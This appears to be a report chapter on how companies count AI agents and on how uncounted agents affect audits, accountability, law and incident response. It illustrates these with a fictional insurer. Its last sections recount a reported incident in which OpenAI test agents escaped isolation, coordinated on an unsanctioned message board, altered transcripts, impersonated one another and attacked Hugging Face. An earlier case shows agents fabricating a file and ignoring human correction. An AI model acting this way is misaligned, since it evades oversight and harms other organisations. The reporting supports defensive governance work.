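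Old entries accumulate quickly. If a company sets up 100 agents a month and each is useful for six months, it has about 600 useful agents at any time. If it never retires any, its inventory will have 3,600 entries after three years, 3,000 of them obsolete. Security staff should keep an obsolete agent on the list as long as its credentials work, since an intruder could use them. But the total would overstate how much the company relies on agents by a factor of six.

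### Separate lists and other companies' agents

Large companies rarely build all their agents in one place. In Baron's survey, 56% of respondents had agents that interact with internal applications, 49% with subscription software, 44% with cloud systems and 34% with staff devices. A supplier's management page normally lists the agents on that supplier's platform, so the company has to merge several lists.

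Suppose Tarn's three main platforms list 900, 800 and 500 agents. The sum is 2,200, but Tarn has 2,000 deployments because 200 appear twice. An agent might run on one platform and have an account on another, for example. To remove the duplicates, Tarn needs a way to match each agent across lists. One list may use an internal number, while another has only a name that an employee typed, such as "Claims helper 2". One platform may also count designs while another counts deployments. Among Baron's respondents, 63% agreed that teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently. IBM recommends using fewer platforms, which would make the lists easier to merge but wouldn't add agents that run outside those platforms.

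Other agents work in a company's systems but belong to somebody else. A broker who sells Tarn's policies has a guest account in its quotation system. If the broker hands this work to an agent, Tarn's records still show the same guest account, with more activity. Tarn could require its partners to declare their agents, but it would have to rely on their reports, and they may not have a complete inventory either.

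Tarn should leave the broker's agent out of its count if it wants to know what it owns and pays for, but include it if it wants to know who can change a quotation. The number of outside agents like this one is probably rising. In the Cequence survey, over 92% of organisations reported more traffic from AI and bots to the applications their customers use, although "bots" also covers much simpler programs. An organisation's own agents may also connect to unknown agents, because an outside tool may itself run on agents. In the same survey, 14% of organisations let their agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol without restriction.

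### Why surveys range from 18% to 96%

IBM, citing research by its Institute for Business Value, reports that 18% of organisations maintain a current and complete inventory of their agents, but its article does not give the sample, date or question wording. In September 2026, a survey by Guild.ai and the polling company Morning Consult found that 96.4% of respondents were confident in their inventory. Comparison with other surveys shows that these two measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other.

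BriefGlance's *AI's Identity Crisis* puts the share of organisations with a real-time inventory at 21%. The figure apparently comes from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran with Strata, another identity-software company. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) asked chief information security officers whether they were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment.

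| Survey | What respondents reported | Result | What the company behind it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | A current and complete inventory | 18% | Software for building and managing agents |
| BriefGlance, on the apparent Strata survey | A real-time inventory | 21% | Identity software |
| Guild.ai and Morning Consult | A requirement to register agents | 35.9% | A platform for running and managing agents |
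| Okta | Confidence in identifying every agent | 47% | Identity software |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | High confidence in visibility of agents | 68% | Software for finding and controlling agents |
| Guild.ai and Morning Consult | Confidence in the inventory | 96.4% | A platform for running and managing agents |

The three lowest results come from questions about what organisations do, and the three highest come from questions about confidence. Guild.ai's own figures show the same split. If 96.4% of organisations are confident and only 35.9% require registration, at least 60.5% are confident without requiring it. Some of these organisations may have good automatic discovery, which could justify their confidence.

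Guild.ai's registration figure is also much easier to reconcile with IBM's 18%. A company can require registration and still have an incomplete list, because employees forget, don't know the rule, or don't realise that what they built is an agent. The share would be 18% if half of the companies that require registration, and no others, had complete and current inventories.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In Veeam's survey, chief executives were far more confident than their security and technology chiefs that the company had a complete picture of its AI systems. A survey that includes many general managers would therefore tend to find more confidence than Okta's, which asked people whose job is to look for gaps.

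Respondents may also mean different things by "agent". A company that recognises only a dozen agents, the average in Salesforce's survey, can easily list them all. The technology executives in the IBM Institute's survey expected an average of 1,661 by 2027, a 38% increase that implies about 1,200 in early 2026. That survey covered 2,000 executives at organisations with about 33,500 employees on average, and it defined an agent as an AI system that can carry out multi-step actions with limited human intervention. Yet 70% of the executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, so many of the totals behind the average must be guesses. In the Strata survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and the Alliance's release says these estimates reveal confusion about what an autonomous agent is.

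The commercial interests of IBM and Guild.ai are a reason to doubt their exact percentages, but they explain little of the gap between the two surveys. IBM can argue that most companies have no proper inventory of their agents, and Guild.ai can argue that companies are too confident in the inventories they have. Both arguments are reasons to buy software that keeps a list.

The Alliance's headline for Token's survey is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents said that they had discovered some in the past year, and they may since have added them to the inventory. Since 68% were highly confident in their visibility, at least half of the respondents must have been confident and also found unknown agents. The Alliance treats this as a contradiction, but it could equally mean that their monitoring works, because companies find unknown agents only if they search for them.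 The 82% figure also doesn't measure how many agents were found, since a company that found one counts the same as a company that found 500.

### Where a company can look

Gartner advises companies to use discovery tools that cover both approved and unapproved software, and IBM recommends searching continuously because new agents keep appearing. Companies can search five main places, but each leaves out a different group of agents.

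| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity directory | Agents with their own accounts | Agents that use an employee's or a shared account |
| Network gateway | Company devices and programs that contact AI services | Personal devices on other networks; agents on a supplier's computers |
| Scan of staff computers | Agent programs and their settings files | Agents in the cloud or on personal devices; many that finish between scans |
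| Supplier reports | Agents on that supplier's platform, including built-in ones | Agents anywhere else |
| Token bills | Model use under each paying account or key | Use through personal subscriptions or fixed-price software |

Identity directories are the easiest place to start counting agents, because most large companies already have one and it may name each account's owner. But they work best for the 36% of Baron's respondents who give agents dedicated identities, and an abandoned agent stays listed until somebody deletes its account.

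Network gateways, the systems through which a company's internet traffic passes, can reveal agents that have no account of their own. However, an agent may contact the same address as an employee chatting with the same model. Timing can help tell them apart, since an agent often sends many requests in quick succession, while a person stops to read. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can also look for the list of tools that a harness sends to the model. This list is better evidence than timing, but decrypting the traffic also lets the company read everything else its employees send.

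Scans of staff computers can find a coding agent on a developer's laptop, along with the settings file that shows which tools it can use. If an employee runs an agent in a web browser, the scan may find only the browser.

**Supplier reports** are often the only way for an organisation to learn about agents that a supplier has built into its software. The organisation has to accept the supplier's definition of an agent, which may include every automated feature or leave out features that act on their own.

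**Token bills** measure how much work models do, but not how many agents a company has. Suppose Tarn's bill shows 300 million tokens in a day. That is 15,000 runs at 20,000 tokens each, or only 5,000 at 60,000, and the number of deployments is unknown in either case. A bill is more useful for finding use that is missing from the inventory. If the agents on Tarn's inventory account for 240 million of those tokens, a fifth of the use comes from something that isn't listed. Many companies couldn't make this comparison promptly, since 85% of the executives in the IBM Institute's survey lacked full real-time visibility of their AI spending.

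All five methods can miss the same agent. An employee might export a customer list, open it on a personal phone, and have an agent work through it under a personal subscription. The agent would not appear in the employer's directory, gateway, scans, supplier reports or bills, and nobody could find it except by asking the employee.

A company could survey a random sample of its employees. If 30 out of 200 admitted to using such an agent, that would be 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. In a company of 5,000, between 500 and 1,000 people would then be using one, provided the sample answered honestly. Employees would be more likely to answer honestly if the survey were anonymous and the company promised not to punish anyone.

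### Estimating the agents on neither list

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose a company's directory lists 400 agents, its gateway records 300, and 120 appear in both. The gateway has picked up 120 of the 400 agents in the directory, or 30%. If it picks up 30% of all the company's agents, then the 300 it recorded are 30% of the total, which must be 1,000:

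estimated total = 400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000

| | Gateway recorded the agent | Gateway missed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| In the directory | 120 | 280 |
| Not in the directory | 180 | 420 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 580 different agents, because adding 400 and 300 counts the 120 shared agents twice. That leaves 420 on neither list. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by a little over 100 either way, so a fair range is about 880 to 1,110.

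The larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that the gateway is as likely to record an agent outside the directory as one inside it. An official agent on a company server will probably appear on both lists, while an employee's private experiment will probably appear on neither. Suppose the company really has 1,250 agents, of two kinds:

| | Number | In the directory | At the gateway | In both |
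|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official agents | 250 | 200 (80%) | 100 (40%) | 80 |
| Unsanctioned agents | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 40 |
| Total | 1,250 | 400 | 300 | 120 |

The lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 1,000, which is 250 too low. The official agents account for most of the overlap and make both methods look more thorough than they are. Agents that neither method can detect increase the error. If another 500 ran only on personal phones, the company would have 1,750 agents, and the formula would still give 1,000.

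Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 100 of the directory's entries are agents that no longer run, only 300 are live, and the estimate should be 300 × 300 ÷ 120 = 750. If staff fail to recognise 30 of the agents that appear on both lists, the overlap looks like 90 and the estimate rises to 1,333. Such matches are easy to miss because the directory lists an account while the gateway may record only a laptop or a key. The estimate can also be too high if the two methods tend to find different agents, for example if most agents with accounts run on suppliers' computers that the gateway can't monitor.

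The company should therefore remove dead entries and match the lists by hand before using the formula. It can then be sure it has at least 580 agents. The total of 1,000 is a reasonable guess, and is more likely to be too low than too high if both methods tend to miss unsanctioned agents.

A third list, such as a scan of staff computers, lets the company check its estimate. It can repeat the calculation for each pair of lists, and if the totals are far apart, the methods are not independent. Three similar totals would be reassuring, though they still wouldn't include the agents on personal phones. Even a good estimate of 420 missing agents doesn't show where they are, and the company has to find each one before assigning it an owner or removing its permissions.

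## How uncounted agents affect accountability and audits

A company can be answerable for an agent it doesn't know it has. Suppose a customer of Tarn, the invented insurer, receives an email refusing her claim, and nobody at Tarn remembers sending it. To find out who is responsible, Tarn has to work back from the email to a person. This process, called attribution, traces the action to the instance that performed it, then to the credential that let the instance in, the deployer that set its permissions, and the principal on whose behalf it acted.

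### From an email back to a person

Each link in the chain depends on a different record, and an agent that is on no list weakens some links more than others.

| Link | Record that establishes it | If the agent is on no list |
|---|---|---|
| Action to instance | The harness's log of each run | Nobody knows where the log is, or whether there is one |
| Instance to credential | The mail system's access log | This link usually survives, because the mail system records which credential it accepted |
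| Credential to deployer | The directory of accounts and keys | The trail leads to Tarn, but perhaps not to a department |
| Deployer to principal | The inventory's entry for the owner, or a record of who assigned the task | Nobody knows whom the agent was working for |

Investigators will probably start with the credential, since even an unlisted agent needs one to get into Tarn's mail system. Tarn starts 15,000 instances a day on 25 credentials, an average of 600 per credential. But only about 150 instances run at any moment, so if the access log records the exact time of the email, there are about six candidates, few enough for Tarn to check by hand.

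An unlisted agent with the same key wouldn't be among the six agents being investigated. If the investigators clear all six, they learn only that something else has the key. They might instead settle on the most likely of the six and blame its owner for an email the agent never sent.

Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution, which establishes which agent caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which establishes who authorised it. Principal attribution fails if several people share the agent's credential, if the agent serves many people without recording whose task it is doing, or if the identity system doesn't link the agent to an owner. These failures can also happen with listed agents, so a complete inventory wouldn't be enough to establish who authorised an outcome. Reid and colleagues think companies could close these gaps with existing technology.

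In Baron's survey of IT and security professionals, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever initiated them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Respondents could presumably answer only for the agents they knew about.

### Who answers for an unwanted action

The same survey asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended or undesired:

- security or IT teams: 28%
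- development or engineering teams: 25%
- business or product owners: 18%
- unsure: 15%
- several teams together: 9%
- the user who started the agent: 6%

Baron treats this spread as a sign of diffuse accountability, but the answers come from different organisations, and could vary about as much if each organisation had a clear rule and the rules differed. The 15% who were unsure are better evidence of a problem, although some of them may be among the 18% of respondents who reported using no agents. Respondents may also have named security or IT so often because they work there and expect to have to fix the resulting problems.

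The survey also asked who mainly decides how agents log in and what they can reach. Security was named by 28% and IT by 19%, or 47% together, but only 28% said that security or IT is accountable for an unwanted action. So in at least 19% of organisations, these teams control agents' access, but someone else is accountable for the results, shares that responsibility with them, or isn't known. A business owner in such a company could be blamed for an agent whose permissions she never saw.

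In a different Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by SecurityBrief US, 51% of organisations named unclear ownership or accountability, together with excessive permissions, as their biggest problems. The figure combines the two problems, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability before anything goes wrong, for example to the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions. Tarn could extend this to agents it hasn't found by making the registered holder of a credential responsible for anything that uses it. Someone would then be accountable for every action in its systems, even if Tarn couldn't count the agents. The rule would be harsh on an employee whose key a colleague had copied, but it would give everyone a reason to stop sharing keys.

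### One flood repair, three companies

Attribution is harder when an action passes through several companies, because each keeps its own records. Reid and colleagues give an example in which a purchasing agent closes a deal above a limit that its owner has since lowered. The version here adds a third company and an unlisted agent. Like Tarn, Brill, which arranges repairs for insurers, and Coe, a builder, are fictional.

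1. A manager at Tarn authorises a claims agent to spend up to $20,000 on a flooded kitchen. The agent checks this limit once, before it begins negotiating with Brill.
2. The next day, the manager realises that she meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in Tarn's access system. The agent doesn't check again.
3. An employee at Brill has set up an agent to answer his email under his own login, and hasn't told anyone. That night it agrees on $18,000 with Tarn's agent and orders the work from Coe.
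4. Coe's scheduling agent sends builders at eight the next morning. They have torn out the kitchen before anyone at Tarn reads the confirmation.

| Company | What its own records show | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn | A limit of $10,000 and an agreement for $18,000 | Whether a person or an agent accepted the deal at Brill |
| Brill | An employee who agreed a price with a customer and placed an order | That Tarn had lowered its limit, or that an agent was using the employee's account |
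| Coe | A valid order from a regular customer | What Tarn had authorised |

If Tarn and Brill compared their records, they would find that Tarn's agent agreed to the price hours after the manager had lowered the limit, which explains the overspending. But the combined records would still list Brill's employee as the person who made the deal. He would truthfully deny it, and Brill would have to search his laptop to find out why he was listed.

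Reid and colleagues want companies in this position to share identities that any of them can check, a log that reveals tampering, and a signed record from each company of what its own agents did. They point out that a signature commits a company to its account but doesn't prove the account is true. Brill could sign its record in good faith and still name the wrong actor, because it doesn't know the agent exists.

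The overspending would have happened even if Brill had registered the agent. The companies could probably settle the bill without finding the agent, since the order came from a Brill account. Finding it still matters, because until Brill does, the agent can keep making deals at night.

The controls that Reid and colleagues suggest for such deals don't depend on an inventory. Tarn's agent could recheck its authority just before committing, both agents could confirm the terms in a fixed format, and the deal could take effect only after a cooling-off period. Any of these might have saved the kitchen. The fixed format would also help when companies use the same word differently, as "authorised" might mean "covered by the policy" at Tarn and "start work" at Brill.

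### Harms that no single agent caused

Sometimes investigators can't identify a culprit even with complete records. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many actions, each reasonable by itself. No single action is decisive in these cases, so an investigator can attribute the harm only to the whole group of agents.

One reported case comes from the AI Village, an experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event. One, running OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When it asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't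 exist.

Responsibility in this case is only partly diffuse, because the case began with o3's invention. But the invention would probably have done little harm if Sonnet hadn't created the file or if the other agents had accepted correction. Investigators could work this out because they knew which agents were taking part and could read what those agents had written. If an unlisted agent had created the file, its origin would have been much harder to explain.

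Prices can rise in a similar way. If several sellers' agents each learn that rivals match price cuts, they may all stop cutting prices without communicating or being told to collude. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software. That software didn't use language models. Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices.

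They could do so because they had detailed price data for the whole market. A regulator investigating agents that negotiate prices in private would not have such data, and would need to know which sellers used agents and when each seller started using them. The sellers would have little reason to volunteer this, since they profit from the higher prices. Even if each seller kept a complete inventory of its own agents, no single inventory would cover the whole market.

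### What an auditor can conclude from a partial list

An auditor who can't test every agent tests a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. That conclusion is valid only for agents that could have been sampled.

Take the company whose two incomplete lists together named 580 agents and suggested that another 420 were on neither. An auditor picks 60 of the 580 at random, checks whether their permissions follow company policy, and finds no breach. If 5% of the listed agents were in breach, the chance of picking 60 without finding one would be:

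0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 5% of the listed agents are in breach. That is 29 agents. But the audit provides no evidence about the 420 unlisted ones, and in the worst case all of them are in breach:

(29 + 420) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 45%

The true share may be much lower. If a third of the unlisted agents were in breach, the overall share in breach would be at most about 17%. But the auditor can't assume that unlisted agents resemble listed ones. Nobody has reviewed the unlisted agents' permissions, and some employees may have left an agent off the list because it broke a rule.

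Testing more of the listed agents hardly helps:

| What the auditor does, finding no breach | Upper bound for listed agents | Upper bound for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 60 of the 580 listed agents | 5% | 45% |
| Tests all 580 | 0% | 42% |
| Tests 60 after the company has found half of the missing agents | 5% | 25% |
| Tests 60 after the company has found all of them | 5% | 5% |

Finding half of the missing agents lowers the bound by 20 percentage points, compared with three points for 520 extra tests. The total of 1,000 agents is an estimate. Over its likely range of 880 to 1,110, the bound in the first row runs from 37% to 50%.

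An auditor can also start with records of activity and trace them back to the list of agents. Financial auditors look for missing entries in a similar way, by starting with invoices or goods in a warehouse and checking that each appears in the accounts. For agents, the auditor could pick 60 emails at random from the mail system's log and trace each to a listed agent or a person who confirms sending it. If all 60 can be traced, the auditor can be about 95% confident that at most 5% of the emails came from unlisted agents. This method can find unlisted agents without a complete inventory, provided nobody has altered the log. But it measures their share of emails rather than their number, so it could easily miss a dangerous agent that rarely sends any. It also depends on employees remembering what they sent.

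Even for a listed agent, a clean audit is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary program, because an agent that behaved well during the test may not do so the next day. If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of a hundred, an auditor who examines twenty runs has about an 82% chance of seeing no violation. Auditors can reach firmer conclusions about permissions, which stay the same until somebody changes them.

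Auditors may get little help from the agents' developers. According to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), fewer than 10% of the developers of the 67 agents in a public index reported an external safety evaluation. Developers may have published more since then.

### Whether the law requires a list

Four recent measures in Europe and the United States deal with records or audits of AI, but none requires an ordinary company to list or count all its agents.

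| Measure | Whom it covers | What it provides for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Logs, human oversight and some registration | Most of these duties start in December 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | A yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state registry of auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
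| White House accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act comes closest, because it places duties on companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. A company that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep any logs the company controls for at least six months. A company can't do this for systems it doesn't know about, so the Act in effect requires an inventory of the high-risk ones. Pricing life or health insurance for individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, but sending renewal offers to businesses is not, so most of Tarn's agents would probably fall outside these duties.

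The Act also requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but by system rather than by running copy, so a single entry could cover any number of instances. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems.

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits concern how large developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,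 or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far more harm than sixty wrong insurance offers would cause.

The Illinois law may still cover some agents. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), it requires large developers to address the risks of using frontier models internally and to send the state periodic summaries of their assessments. A developer with tens of thousands of agents working on its own research would have to consider them, and an auditor could reasonably ask how many there were. A company that only buys agents from the developer has no such duty. Cities probably can't impose one, because the law reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

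Under AB 1405, California will keep a registry of auditors rather than agents. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed the bill together with SB 813, which covers how outside organisations may assess AI systems and models. According to CalMatters' copy of AB 1405 from before it was signed, auditors who break the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the Attorney General. A California State Assembly analysis of the 2025 version defined a covered audit as one that another state law requires. If that definition survived later amendments, AB 1405 creates no new duty to have agents audited.

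California already requires its Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1405* (2025). An agent that decides who receives a benefit could qualify, while one that drafts letters probably wouldn't. The law doesn't cover private companies, but it shows that a government can require a list without first defining what an agent is.

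*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. An outside auditor could ask the six companies that signed it for a list of their agents, but the accord gives nobody a legal right to one. The accord also doesn't apply to the thousands of other companies that use these firms' models.

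### Would strict liability make a count unnecessary?

Perhaps the law could hold deployers strictly liable without relying on lists of agents. A company would then pay for the harm its agents cause even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would give it a financial reason to find and control its agents, and a court wouldn't need to know how many there were.

This is a proposal, not current law. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and they note that the EU AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. Ordinary contract and injury law still applies, but according to AI Frontiers it leaves basic questions open, such as whether an agent's actions bind the user who instructed it and how courts would divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries.

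Strict liability would work well for the customer whose claim Tarn's agent refused. She would have to show that the email came from Tarn and cost her money, but not which agent wrote it or that anyone was careless. Tarn would owe her the same amount however many agents it had, and whether or not this one was on a list.

She would still have to prove that the email came from Tarn. Detailed logs help a company correct its agents, but they also help victims prove that one of those agents harmed them, so a company worried about lawsuits might keep fewer logs. Courts could counter this by presuming that the company's agent was responsible whenever the company should have kept a log and didn't.

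The proposal is weaker against diffuse harm. If a dozen sellers' agents drift towards higher prices, a court has no single deployer to hold liable, and each customer may lose too little to sue. Even under strict liability, someone would still have to find out which sellers were using agents.

Liability also fails when the deployer can't pay. Suppose a firm has assets of $1 million, and its agents have a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the firm can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $1,000. A control that costs $5,000 a year and prevents the accident would be worth buying for society, but not for the firm.

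The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as for drivers. To set a premium, an insurer would want to know how many agents the firm runs and what each can access. A firm that declared 580 agents and had another 420 it didn't know about would pay too little, and might discover after an accident that its policy didn't cover the agent that caused it.

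## How uncounted agents affect incident response

People responding to an incident have to act while the agents are still running, whereas an auditor can spend weeks on an incomplete list of agents. Responders must find out which agents are involved, what those agents can reach, and whether all of them have stopped. Agents missing from the list make all of this harder. But even a full list may not be enough. In July 2026, agents launched by OpenAI attacked another company, and OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own.

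### What responders have to establish

Suppose Tarn, the invented insurer, learns that one of its agents is emailing customers' contracts to strangers. The mail log shows that the emails went out under the sales key, which about 80 deployments share. If Tarn has listed only 60 of them, and each of the 80 is equally likely to be at fault, there is a one in four chance that the agent isn't on the list its staff are searching.

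Staff also need to know what else the agent can do, so they can protect the right systems. If the agent is listed, they can look up its permissions. If it is unlisted, they can work out the most it could do with the sales key, but not what it could do with any other key it holds.

Whether every agent has stopped is the question that depends most on a count. Suppose 700 agents are involved and responders have a 99% chance of finding and stopping each one. About seven would still be running, and the chance of having stopped them all would be:

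0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009, or less than one in a thousand

If responders stopped 693 of 700 agents, they couldn't tell that they had missed seven unless they knew the total. An hour without suspicious activity wouldn't show that all the agents had been stopped, because one may be waiting for a timer or for another agent's reply.

### Tens of thousands launched, 700 in the attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a closed research environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Some of the agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

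Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted the agents afterwards. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access and could redact non-public information, but didn't pay them. Their figures, together with Hugging Face's own, show how much the size of the incident depends on the unit:

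| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies whose agents took part | 1 |
| Models involved | 2 |
| Agents launched in the test | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used an unsanctioned message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Attackers' actions that Hugging Face reconstructed | About 17,600 |

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, then 6% of them used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. The agents got out of the isolation OpenAI had intended for them. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had altered about 7% of them, though OpenAI reports that the logs its graders and monitors see were unaffected.

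The responders' knowledge grew slowly, and the number of agents came last:

| Date in 2026 | Event | What responders knew about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network | They belonged to an ExploitGym test and were using a message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know about the attack |
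| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | They were AI agents, but nobody knew whose |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym tests | They were attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare credentials | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a leftover version of the model | The earlier shutdown had missed one |
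| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues publish their count | About 700 had joined the attack |

The alert of 27 June was the best early chance to intervene. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the activity to the right test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board a month earlier. But this information didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who in early July still didn't realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

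Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal store of software packages. OpenAI took the store offline the next day, replaced it, revoked the agents' credentials and paused several tests. It restarted cyber tests on 7 July without having found out why the agents had behaved as they did, and by the following evening agents had set up a new message board.

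### One agent or hundreds

Early accounts gave little idea of how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" that used an unknown model. The headline of Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) mentioned a single agent. When the count of 700 was reported, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted it with "one or two". OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company told the Examiner that the count was accurate.

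The early accounts were understandable, because a victim sees the actions but not how many agents took them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters, over four and a half days. One agent acting every 22 seconds could have produced that total, as could 700 agents taking about 25 actions each.

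Hugging Face closed the flaw that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It didn't need to know how many agents were involved, because those steps work against any number.

Knowing whose agents they were would have been more useful, since their owner could have stopped them at the source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating what it took to be a separate problem, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same. In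 its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

The match identified the company but no individual agents. That was enough for OpenAI to take responsibility publicly the next day, more than a month before anyone published a count of the agents.

Credentials had been much less helpful inside OpenAI, because many research workloads shared a single credential for the software store. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents on the later message board still used names they had chosen themselves. The agents developed a way to sign their messages after some had impersonated others.

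### How investigators arrived at 700

Wijk and colleagues needed six days over three visits to OpenAI to produce their count. On the first two visits they worked with up to 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI searched its records for transcripts that mentioned the message board and found 1,196, which is presumably the source of the 1,200 figure.

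They then tested whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The test could miss an agent that read the board but wrote little.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and nobody could have read them all in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in model use. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and might have lied without anyone noticing. The investigators checked what they could by hand. The figure of 700 is therefore good evidence that hundreds of agents took part in the attack,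 but the true number could easily be dozens higher or lower.

It also covers only the days up to 13 July. Agents had used earlier message boards since May, and others attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigation did not cover those agents, so there is still no published total for the whole affair.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its logs, and says the work took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open model running on its own computers, and advises other companies to have one ready.

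### Why OpenAI stopped whole classes of agents

Responders at OpenAI couldn't wait for a list of the 700. They cut off large groups of agents that had something in common, whether or not each one had done anything wrong:

| What OpenAI cut off | When | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' credentials for the software store | 5 July | Agents that found another way in |
| The ExploitGym test, first the running copies and then all new ones | 19–20 July | The same models at work on other tasks |
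| The family of research models behind most of the attack | By 23 July | Versions that nobody had listed, and agents running on other models |

Checking the agents one by one would have taken far too long. If a responder needed five minutes to decide whether an agent was involved, checking 20,000 agents would have taken almost 1,700 hours, or about a week for ten people working around the clock. Checking only the 700 would have taken 58 hours of work, and no one knew which 700 to check.

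The group of attackers was also growing. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. An agent that a responder cleared at noon might have been attacking Hugging Face by one o'clock. The agents ran on similar models, had similar tasks and read the same messages, so their common features predicted their next actions better than their individual records did. Another advantage of blocking the whole test was that it prevented new agents from starting.

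Mistakes were cheap as well. If OpenAI stopped an innocent agent, it lost part of a test that it could run again.

Tarn would find this harder because all 2,000 of its deployments use the same model, and blocking it would halt claims, renewals and customer service together. It would need smaller groups, such as all the agents that share a key, all those built from one design, or all those that can send mail outside the company. It needs to decide on these groups beforehand and check that it can switch each one off. Tarn can do this without knowing how many agents are in a group, as long as it knows that its control reaches all of them.

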